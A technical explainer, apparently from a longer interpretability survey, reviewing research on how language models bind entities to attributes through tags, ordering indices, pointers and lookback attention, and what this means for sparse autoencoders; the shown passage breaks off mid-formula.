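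LLaMA-30b behaved as expected if it binds with tags. Swapping a country made the new country's capital the likely answer for the original name and left the answer for the other person unchanged. Swapping a name attached the new name to the original country. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both members of a pair, the model answered correctly about the new person and gave all the candidate answers roughly equal probability when asked about the person they had removed. They call this property factorizability, meaning that each vector contributes its own word and the model can combine it with a vector it has never appeared with.

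The second experiment changed the apparent positions of the tokens. LLaMA models use rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position when an attention head compares two tokens, instead of adding it to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the apparent positions of the two names in small steps until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries.

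Exchanging the names made almost no difference to the answers, though it would have reversed them if the model had matched names to countries by position. As a country moved later in the prompt, it gradually became a slightly more likely answer, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt consider this a bias towards recent tokens. In most of their other experiments, they corrected for it by subtracting each answer's median log probability before checking which answer scored highest.

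So the lookup doesn't depend much on the tokens' positions when the model answers. But a vector could still encode whether its word came first or second, because moving the vector doesn't change its contents. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that the vectors do encode order and that changing this information changes the pairing.

### Changing only the tag

Replacing a whole vector moves the word and the tag together. If the two really are added, it should be possible to change the tag and leave the word in place. Feng and Steinhardt had no direct way to measure a tag, but they could estimate the difference between two:

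$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

They averaged the difference between the activations at the second country and those at the first over 500 samples. The countries varied from prompt to prompt, so their contributions should mostly cancel and leave the difference between the tags. They estimated $\Delta_E(1)$ for names the same way.

They then added $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second. In our example, France would have the tag that matches Bob's, and Thailand the one that matches Alice's. Swapping only the names' tags should also reverse the pairing. Swapping the tags on both names and countries should restore the original pairing, because Alice's and France's new tags would match.

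The table shows how often LLaMA-30b gave the answer that was correct for the original prompt. As a control, Feng and Steinhardt repeated the changes with vectors of the same length in random directions.

| Tags swapped | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | | |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
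| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The measure compares only the two answers in the prompt, so an accuracy near zero means the model ranked the other person's city higher almost every time. Simply damaging the activations would have pushed accuracy towards 0.5. The recovery when both tags change is also hard to explain without some kind of matching.

The results are weaker evidence that the sum is exact, because accuracy depends only on which of two answers scored higher. The vector at "Alice" could also contain an interaction term, a part specific to the combination of Alice and tag 0 that remains after subtracting the separate contributions of the name and the tag. If this term were too small to change the answer, it would not affect the measured accuracy.

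Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model could reason with the altered pairings. A harder version of the task adds statements such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour Elizabeth likes, so the model has to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris and Paris to tan. LLaMA-65b, a larger model, had an accuracy of 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. If a tag swap fully reversed the pairing, accuracy should fall to about 0.27 and 0.21. Swapping either the names' or the countries' tags lowered it to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77. So the later steps of the reasoning seem to use the new pairing just as they used the old one.

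Another variant had three terms in each statement, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." The two statements always shared one term, and the question gave one of the other two and asked for the last. Feng and Steinhardt tested all six ways of assigning these roles to names, countries and hobbies. Swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.03 or less every time, and swapping both sets restored it to at least 0.99. This suggests that a tag can mark a whole statement and not just a pair. But because the statements always shared a term, each test only needed tags on the other two. A harder test would have all three terms differ and then move each one separately.

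### A continuous space of tags

Feng and Steinhardt found that a model's tags are more flexible than a short, fixed list. They estimated the tag differences $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$ from prompts with three entity-attribute pairs and used them as the axes of a plane. In prompts with two pairs, they first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added one point on the plane to the first pair and another point to the second. Each point stood for two vectors, one for the entity and one for the attribute.

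Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two points were close together but was consistently high when they were far apart, even for points well outside the triangle formed by the three original tags. LLaMA-13b could therefore use tags that were mixtures of the ones it normally produced, including mixtures with negative coefficients. Random directions do not work as tags, which suggests that the model has a particular subspace for binding and can distinguish two tags if they are far enough apart in it.

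Because these experiments only measured differences between tags of the same kind, they could not show how a name's tag is related to the matching country's tag. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, proposed that a matrix $H$ of low rank connects the two, so that the score

$$b_E(k)^{\top} H\, b_A(k')$$

is high only when $k = k'$. They also assumed that $H$ ignores the parts of the activations that represent the words themselves. An attention head can compute a score of this form, since it multiplies the vector at one token by a matrix and takes the inner product with the vector at another. In the earlier paper, Feng and Steinhardt had already speculated that some heads compare tags this way.

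To estimate $H$ in Tulu-2-13b, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, Feng and colleagues moved the two pairs' tags to their midpoint, so that the model should have answered at chance. They then calculated which small changes to a name and a country would together restore the correct answer. These changes defined a low-dimensional subspace, and swapping only the parts of two names' activations that lay in this subspace exchanged their attributes. The subspace also worked in prompts with three people, although they had calculated it from prompts with two. They later used it in propositional probes, which extract statements such as "Greg is a nurse" from the activations.

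Their method has an advantage over averaging, which captures only the tags that occur in a particular set of prompts. $H$ describes which directions the model responds to, whether or not those prompts use them. For the same reason, neither $H$ nor the experiment with mixed tags shows which tags the model produces when it reads ordinary text.

### Other tasks and models

If tags are independent of content, tags from one task should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with three pairs in the capitals task. They removed the task's own tag differences, which brought accuracy down to about chance, and added differences that they had estimated elsewhere:

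| Source of the tags | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| Capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| Names listed first, then countries | 0.87 |
| Names and foods | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Names and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |
| No tags | 0.30 |

Guessing would give 0.33. The second row comes from prompts of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." No name is next to its own country in these sentences, so the tags can't simply mark words in the same clause.

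The colour-and-shape prompts have sentences like "The square is green" and questions like "Which shape is colored green?", so the colour is the entity and the shape is the attribute. Tags from colours were applied to names, and tags from shapes were applied to countries. These tags recovered about 70% of the accuracy that the capitals task's own tags added over random vectors, even though the attribute comes before the entity in the colour-and-shape task and after it in the capitals task. The remaining gap suggests that tags are not fully independent of the task. Results for the biographies were much worse, but each biography was about a sentence long, which is a poor fit for a method that changes the tag at one or two tokens.

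Feng and Steinhardt also rotated the tags of three pairs in models of different sizes from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, a set of openly available research models. The intervention worked better in larger models, and they found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested. They saw this as a hopeful sign for interpretability, since the larger models had tidier representations. In a multiple-choice task, however, a fine-tuned model used a different mechanism, binding each label directly to its answer option without a tag. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so today's much stronger models may bind differently.

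A recent experiment suggests that a network's size matters less than its training data, at least for networks trained only to bind attributes to entities. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". The tokens were arbitrary, and every sequence had a new pairing. Their transformer had the architecture of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with roughly 100 million parameters.

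Li and Webb averaged the activations at the final token over many prompts that asked about the first entity-attribute pair, and did the same for the second pair. Exchanging one average for the other made the network give the other entity's attribute in 100% of tests. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the averages could not contain information about the specific test entities.

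The exchange worked 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with every larger vocabulary tested. Five entities and five attributes allow at most 800 different prompts of this kind, so a network could rely on rules for particular tokens. With thousands of tokens, such rules become impractical, and a tag that works for any token requires far fewer resources. This fits the earlier argument that conjunctive codes are practical only when there are few combinations.

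To see how the transformer finds the answer, Li and Webb also compared prompts that had the same pairings and the same question but listed the pairs in opposite orders. Copying the output of certain attention heads from one prompt to the other made the network choose the wrong attribute, the one listed where the correct attribute had been in the first prompt. Copying the output of a head that carried the answer itself would have had no such effect, because the answer was the same in both prompts. Two heads in the first layer carried this position information to the final token, and heads in later layers then fetched the attribute. The final vector therefore gets a position tag first and then one attribute, so it doesn't need to hold both pairs.

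In this experiment, a pair's tag is its place in the order of the pairs. Li and Webb swapped the tag at the question token, while Feng and Steinhardt changed tags in the context. The two studies agree more about the lookup than about what the tags contain. Li and Webb also got a rate of 100% with a plain feed-forward network, which has no attention and processes the whole prompt as one vector of 1,024 numbers. Tags of some kind can therefore develop without separate token vectors, although Li and Webb do not know how the feed-forward network implements them.

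### A factored dictionary for tagged tokens

Feng and Steinhardt did not train any dictionaries, so the consequences for SAEs are an inference from their results. If the vector at a name is the sum of a name and a tag, then an ideal dictionary needs one direction for each name and one for each tag. For 1,000 names and 8 tags, that is 1,008 directions. A dictionary with a composite latent for every name with every tag would need 8,000. (Feng and Steinhardt tested at most three pairs at once, so the number 8 is only for illustration.)

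Adding 200 countries, with 8 tags of their own, increases the factored dictionary to 1,216 directions and the composite one to 9,600. A dictionary with a latent for every name-country pair, such as "Alice lives in France", would need 200,000. Under the binding ID mechanism, the model has no pair-specific directions at these tokens and doesn't need them to handle a new pair.

The factored dictionary doesn't have a latent for the fact that Alice goes with France. Suppose that the prompt instead puts Alice in Thailand and Bob in France, with the names in the same order:

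| Token | Latents, Alice in France | Latents, Alice in Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice, name tag 0 | Alice, name tag 0 |
| Bob | Bob, name tag 1 | Bob, name tag 1 |
| France | France, country tag 0 | France, country tag 1 |
| Thailand | Thailand, country tag 1 | Thailand, country tag 0 |

The same eight latents are active in both prompts, so a list of the latents active anywhere in a prompt cannot distinguish the two. A plain sum of features has the same ambiguity. To find out who lives where, a researcher has to know which latents are active at the same token and that name tag 0 matches country tag 0. A dictionary shows which latents are active at the same token but not which tags match, because the match depends on how later layers compare two vectors.

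Composite latents would help only partly. "France with tag 0" and "France with tag 1" are different latents, so the two lists would no longer be the same. But neither latent represents Alice, and the researcher would still need to know which tags match.

A real SAE might learn such composites anyway. A tagged name activates a name and a tag together, so the sparsity penalty can favour merging them, as with the red triangle. The SAE might then learn latents for common names, such as "Alice, when she is the first person mentioned". Such a latent could look like evidence for a conjunctive code, even though the network had only added a name and a tag.

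### Why an SAE may not find clean tag latents

The count of 1,008 assumes that the eight tags are eight fixed directions. Wattenberg and Viégas doubt that a dictionary learner would find such directions. The tags in a prompt only need to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them, so they could be different in every prompt. A method that looks for directions that recur across many inputs might then find no useful signal.

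Even if an SAE found a direction for a tag, the latent could be hard to interpret. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and for a name tag these might be Alice in one text, Bob in another and a colour in a third. The tag connects two things without describing either, which Wattenberg and Viégas describe as encoding information by reference instead of by value.

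A continuous space also makes it unclear how many latents there should be. Suppose the tags could be anywhere on a circle in a plane. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every tag exactly if two of them may be active at once. If only one may be active, the SAE needs 32 latents spread around the circle to keep the error below 10% of the tag's length, and 63 to keep it below 5%.

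Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. If a feature varies freely in at least part of a $d$-dimensional subspace and at most $k < d$ latents may be active for it, the number of directions needed is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the length of the feature's vector, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on either. With one active latent, halving the error at least roughly doubles this minimum in two dimensions and multiplies it by eight in four.

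An SAE that allows enough active latents can avoid this problem, but the L1 penalty may still lead it to use more directions than necessary. On a circle of radius 1, the four latents along the axes give an average penalty of $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. A large set of latents pointing in all directions can represent almost every tag with a single latent, for a penalty close to 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for features spread evenly over a sphere and a small enough L1 penalty, adding a suitable extra direction to a complete set of axes always lowers the loss. Their proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active instead of using an L1 penalty.

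Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this happen when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and dozens of latents ended up covering small arcs. Such latents could take dictionary space from rarer features. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs divided the space less finely, and adding latents soon made little difference. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case is closer to real activations.

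Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as years, temperatures and days of the week. The SAEs generally spread each concept over more latents than the concept has dimensions. These latents were partly redundant, and individual latents responded to overlapping parts of the concept's range. If binding tags vary in a similar way, we should expect an SAE to spread them over several latents too, but Bhalla and colleagues did not study tags.

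An SAE trained on prompts from a single template could plausibly find a clean latent for each tag, because the tags seem to be similar from prompt to prompt. Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps worked with averages over hundreds of prompts, and they would probably have failed if the first pair's tag had been a new random vector each time. The experiments with mixed tags show that a model can use a continuous range of tags, but not that it normally does.

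An SAE normally trains on much more varied text. The drop from 0.88 to 0.71 when the tags came from colours and shapes suggests that tags differ somewhat between kinds of sentences. *Slot Machines* (2026) also describes them as depending partly on the verb, so "prepares" and "consumes" would produce different tags. The more the tags vary, the less likely an SAE is to give each one a single latent.

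## How models find the bound attribute by order, content and pointer

Feng and Steinhardt showed that matching tags link an entity to its attribute, but they did not show what the tags contain. One simple possibility is that the tags number the pairs. The model could mark both members of the first pair as "first" and both members of the second as "second", then find the attribute whose number matches the entity's.

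### Order in a list and position in the text

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found a count of this kind, known as an ordering index. Each prompt placed seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and then asked what one box contained. They collected activations from 1,000 prompts, at the box's letter in the question, and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they were listed, regardless of their letters.

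To test whether the model uses this direction, they moved the activation of the first box, which held the coffee, along it in equal steps. One step changed the answer to "stone" and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of the fourth object, while four, five and six steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. Other prompts had similar repeats and skips, probably because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. The ordering index therefore looks more like a single graded quantity than seven separate tags.

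This need not contradict Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model gives almost the same answers when two names exchange positions, because order in a list is different from token position. Adding "I see that" to the start of a prompt about Alice and Bob moves Bob's name three words later, but he is still the second person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui put filler phrases of different lengths before their lists and found that the value along their direction correlated strongly with place in the list and hardly at all with filler length. They also repeated a fixed statement about another box so that boxes with different places in the list ended up at the same token position, and the direction still separated them.

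The two results are compatible. Feng and Steinhardt moved the vector at "Bob" without changing its contents, so it still recorded that Bob was the second person.

The ordering index also appears when there is nothing to bind. When the prompts mentioned an apple in one place and Box E in another, without linking them, the indices of objects and boxes were almost as strongly correlated as before. The model seems to compute this index regardless and then use it as a tag. The vector at the box's letter needs to hold the letter and a place in the list, but not the object. The study covered only the tokens in the question, so it does not show what the matching tokens in the context contain.

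### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the lookup from the context to the answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In its stories, two characters each fill a container, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

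Prakash and colleagues found a pattern they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "second character". One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs the payload. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and fetches the payload. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because the story comes before the question.

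The model answers the question about Carla's cup with two lookbacks:

1. By layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds the ordering indices of Carla and the cup, as well as its own index as the second drink.
2. The final token of the prompt holds pointers to the second character and the second container. These match the addresses at "coffee", and the model fetches "second drink".
3. "Second drink" is now a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

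The best evidence for these steps comes from an interchange intervention. Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is "tea", and copied the vector at its final token into the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so the vector already held the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have held something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

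The vector at "coffee" holds a word and three ordering indices, which is more than a binding ID requires but still describes only one event. The word and the indices could all be separate directions that the model adds together. The stories don't test this well, because the first character normally fills the first container with the first drink. A single direction for "second character, second container, second drink" would explain the swaps equally well.

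The final token never needs a list of which attribute belongs to which entity. Even when the story states that Bob can see Carla's actions, the model seems to use another lookback. It assigns the sentence its own identifier, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla, probably her ordering index.

### Jam, ale or pie

With two characters, an ordering index is enough to find the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 pairs or triples and found that models also use two other mechanisms. Their main experiment uses two prompts, which pair people with things they love:

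| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They copied the vector at the final token from the second prompt into the original prompt, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. The new answer shows which information the model used:

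- If the vector contains "second pair", the model finds the second pair of the original prompt and answers "jam". This is the positional mechanism, which relies on the ordering index.
- If it contains "Ann", the model finds Ann's partner in the original prompt and answers "ale". This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the model finds that word in the original prompt and answers "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.
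- If it contains none of these, the answer remains "tea".

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls the lexical mechanism perhaps the most intuitive of the three. A transformer also needs something like the reflexive mechanism, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", and the model can't find Tim by looking for the person marked with "tea". But the later token "tea" can store a pointer to Tim. The word "tea" in the question copies this pointer from the earlier "tea", and the final token uses it to find Tim.

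The vector might have held the finished answer rather than a pointer, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", a word that did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod". This is what we would expect if it had received a pointer to a word that wasn't there. When they copied the vector one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it could give an answer that was missing from its prompt.

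The experiment covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two did all ten. With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were close to the position it pointed to, which suggests that the ordering index becomes blurred rather than disappearing. A probe also distinguished the middle positions less accurately as the lists got longer.

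In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first, as we would expect from the direction of attention.

### How well the combined model fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group $i$ in the list a score $Y_i$:

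$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the weights $w$ are learned from data. The positional term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$. Its width $\sigma$ is a quadratic function of the position, so it can be larger in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add to the score of only one group.

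They fitted the formula to the answers the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave after interventions with every combination of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. They scored the similarity between the predicted and actual answer probabilities from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). On combinations held out from the fit, the full formula scored 0.95 on average. A purely positional account, which puts all the probability on group $i_P$, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all 20 groups as equally likely.

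The comparison understates how well the positional account does, because it treats the positional signal as exact. With only a bell-curve positional term, the score averages about 0.76, so roughly three fifths of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from letting the positional signal be imprecise, and the rest comes from the lexical and reflexive terms. The interventions also deliberately make the mechanisms point to different groups. In an ordinary prompt they all point to the same group, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues aligned the positional mechanism with one of the others, the model consistently gave the right answer.

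The formula also fitted fairly well when unrelated sentences separated the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of this filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became very blurred in the first half of the list. The paper suggests that this could help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

### What the attribute's token has to contain

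For the lexical mechanism to work, the vector at the token "ale" has to encode "Ann" in some form. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with prompts about boxes. If the pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q, the answer to "Which box is the ball in?" is Q. They took the vectors at "A" and "Q" from a prompt with the ball in box A and the pen in box Q, and copied them to the same letters in the original prompt. The letters and their order were the same in both prompts, so the main difference was which object each box went with. If the model used this information, it should now answer A. In the Gemma model, such swaps worked in layers 12 to 19, about as often as expected from the lexical signal at the final token.

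Blocking attention from the question word to every entity in the list left accuracy at 90% on questions that the model could answer lexically, so the word itself was enough to find its partner. On questions that needed the reflexive mechanism, blocking attention from the word to its earlier mention and the token after that mention reduced accuracy to 6%, because the pointer is stored in the list and the model has to retrieve it first.

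None of this requires a direction for "Ann and ale". An attention head could copy "Ann" to the token "ale" through a matrix $A$, giving the vector

$$x_{\text{ale}} = v_{\text{ale}} + A\,v_{\text{Ann}}$$

where $A\,v_{\text{Ann}}$ is an echo feature that marks Ann as the partner of whatever is at this token. For the earlier example of 1,000 names and 200 countries, an ideal dictionary for the country tokens would need 200 directions for countries and 1,000 echoes of names, far fewer than one for every pair. The echoes would also make the dictionary easier to read than binding IDs do. At "France", the active latents would be "France" and "partner is Alice", so a researcher would not have to work out which tags match.

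The swaps show that the entity's identity is at the attribute's token, but not that the model stores it as an echo. The vector copied to "A" could have contained a direction for "ball in box A", and the answer would have changed in the same way. A stricter test would subtract the vector at "A" when box A holds the pen from the vector at "A" when it holds the ball, then add the difference to the vector at a different box that holds the pen. If each object's echo is the same for every box, the model should now answer as if that box held the ball.

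### A grid of entities and relations

An entity can have several attributes of the same kind. If Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, the model has to track the relation as well as the person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied short stories with three entities and four relations, twelve attributes in all. They fitted a linear map that predicted two numbers from the activation at each attribute: the ordering index of its entity and the ordering index of its relation. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers well. When they plotted the activations along the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

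A grid could be the product of two quite different codes. We can write the average activation for entity $e$ and relation $r$ as

$$h_{e,r} = h_0 + u_e + v_r + w_{e,r}$$

where $u_e$ depends only on the entity's index, $v_r$ only on the relation's index, and the interaction term $w_{e,r}$ on the combination. In an additive code $w_{e,r}$ is zero, and seven directions describe all twelve cells. If every cell has an unrelated direction of its own, the interaction term is large and the model needs twelve.

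The linear predictions don't show which code the model uses. As with the tensor products, a linear map can arrange unrelated directions into a regular pattern, so the plot could look the same for both codes. For the same reason, their finding that the predictions still worked after they renumbered the indices as 1, 3, 9 and 27 doesn't distinguish the two codes.

Dai and colleagues' interventions are more informative. For each step from one index to the next, they calculated an average vector and added it at the relevant token of the question. In a question like "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", shifting the relation index should make the model give a different fact about Jose. These shifts lowered the original answer's score and raised the expected answer's score. In another experiment, they moved the activation at an attribute across the plane of the two main directions. The attribute's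 score was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly outside it.

An additive code would produce this result, since the same step works for different entities. But a separate code for each cell could produce some of it too. With three entities, a third of the average vector for a relation step would come from the cells that the step connects. Adding that vector would make the expected answer somewhat more likely, even if the other two thirds were irrelevant. So the evidence favours an additive code but does not rule out an interaction term. A direct test would estimate the steps without one of the cells and then predict that cell's activation.

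Dai and colleagues also found that a map fitted to stories about one subject often worked poorly on stories about another, but did much better after they added a translation vector to the activations. But they calculated a separate translation for each cell, so choosing the right one requires knowing the entity and the relation in advance. Each translation also lines up the averages of the cells by construction, so the improvement is weak evidence for a shared grid.

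The relation index reflects meaning as well as order. When several relations had similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", their attributes had similar vectors in the subspace. The token for an attribute therefore needs to hold its word, an entity index and a relation index that mixes order and meaning. It still describes only one attribute of one entity, and the other eleven attributes are at their own tokens.

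### After a swap

Pairings can change partway through a text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, followed by a question about what is in Box R.

A transformer can't revise the vectors at earlier tokens, because they never receive information from later ones. If the model updated its record of what every box contains as soon as it read about the swap, it would have to store the new contents at the tokens that follow. For instance, the vector at the full stop after the swap might have to hold three box-object pairs.

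Oh and Demberg found little sign of such an update in four Gemma and Llama models. The models seem to leave the original tags in place and remember only the swap. If the boxes have tags 0, 1 and 2, the swap is a rule

$$\rho(0) = 1, \qquad \rho(1) = 0, \qquad \rho(2) = 2$$

The model applies this rule to the tag of the box in the question. For Box R, tag 0 becomes tag 1, and the model fetches "sock" from its original place in the text.

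Several results support this account. Information about the object went straight from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. When Oh and Demberg replaced the vector at the full stop after the swap with the one from another prompt, it had only a limited effect on the box the question was about. Replacing the vector at the colon where the model answers had a stronger effect, consistent across all three boxes. They cite Tang and colleagues (2026), who likewise argue that language models combine the relevant changes once the question has been asked, instead of updating a state step by step.

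The mechanism takes up a small part of the model. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of heads selects the place to read from. When Oh and Demberg gave these heads the attention pattern from a prompt with the answer in a different place, the model leaned towards the object at that place in the original text, not the object from the other prompt.

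The evidence that these heads match tags is less uniform. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, changing the tag in either the question or the context redirected the heads' attention, and changing both cancelled the effect, as expected if the tags must match. In the Llama models, the tags in the context accounted for most of the effect, and changing both did not cancel it. The task is also simple, with only one relevant swap. The results held with more boxes and an irrelevant second swap, but a long series of changes might require the model to store intermediate results.

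*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also suggests that models reread a pairing when they need it. When two entities each had their own colours, a probe at one entity's token detected that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 7 percentage points in a Qwen model and 9 in a Pythia model. The difference disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The vector at an entity's token can thus contain traces of several attributes without clearly recording which belong to that entity.

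### How binding develops in training

Li and Webb varied the size of the vocabulary and whether a token could be both an entity and an attribute. Exchanging the tags of two pairs always reversed the answer when any token could take either role, but only 44% of the time when each token had a single role during training. Ordinary language is closer to the second condition, since "Alice" is usually an entity and "friendly" usually an attribute. But language is far more varied in other ways, and language models evidently learn to bind attributes to entities anyway.

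Variety also affected how soon an abstract solution developed. In a related task, Li and Webb's networks had to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB with new tokens. With 100 tokens and two patterns, a network solved the task well before it represented the roles abstractly. Changing a token's role had the expected effect only 5% of the time, compared with 95% for ten patterns. With two patterns, the rate still rose sharply if training continued long after the network reached high accuracy. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) saw a similar progression in a transformer trained on small programs. Prakash and colleagues summarise that work as showing that binding developed in three phases, from shallow shortcuts to a systematic mechanism.

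Longer lists are harder to learn. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, trained transformers with 1.3 to 5 million parameters to recall one of $K$ pairs. The typical number of training steps before a network succeeded grew roughly as $K^{2.6}$ in one implementation and $K^{2.1}$ in a separate one, so doubling the number of pairs took about four to six times as many steps. These figures exclude networks that never succeeded within the training budget, which could bias the exponents in either direction.

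Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured how many pairs pretrained models can recall. Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew approximately as the 0.82 power of model size. But size is not the only factor. In a broader comparison, Pythia models passed a similar threshold at three to six pairs, whether they had 410 million or 12 billion parameters, while a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion reached the test's maximum of 24. Newer models generally did better. Among the 11 models, the training recipe had no clear effect after accounting for size, but only three of those models were recent.

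These numbers describe what a model can recall from a prompt. Each pair can stay at its own tokens, so a model that recalls 24 pairs may have no vector that holds more than one.

### Detecting and repairing binding errors

A model may answer wrongly because it never recorded the pairing, or because it failed to use what it had recorded. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Legible Failures*. Their prompts assigned tasks to eight entities, added 64 random tokens and then asked for one entity's task. They trained a linear probe to read the correct task from the vector at the end of the question and tested it on the questions the model got wrong.

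Across 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe was right on about 32% of these questions. Guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt would give 12.5%, or about 14% if the probe always excluded the model's wrong answer. When the experimenters kept the list the same and changed only which entity the question was about, the probe's answer usually changed accordingly, so it was not just detecting which tasks were in the prompt. In some cases, therefore, the right attribute reaches the final token but the model still answers with a wrong one. A blurred ordering index that competes with a correct lexical signal could cause this, but Ravulapalli and colleagues did not test which mechanism was responsible.

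Disagreement between the probe and the model is a useful warning that the model's answer may be wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, and made the score negative if the probe disagreed with the model. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one. Their score beat the model's own confidence by about 8 percentage points. It beat the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of uncertainty that needs no probe, by only 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

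To repair errors, they pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \,\frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_{e}}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_{e} \rVert}$$

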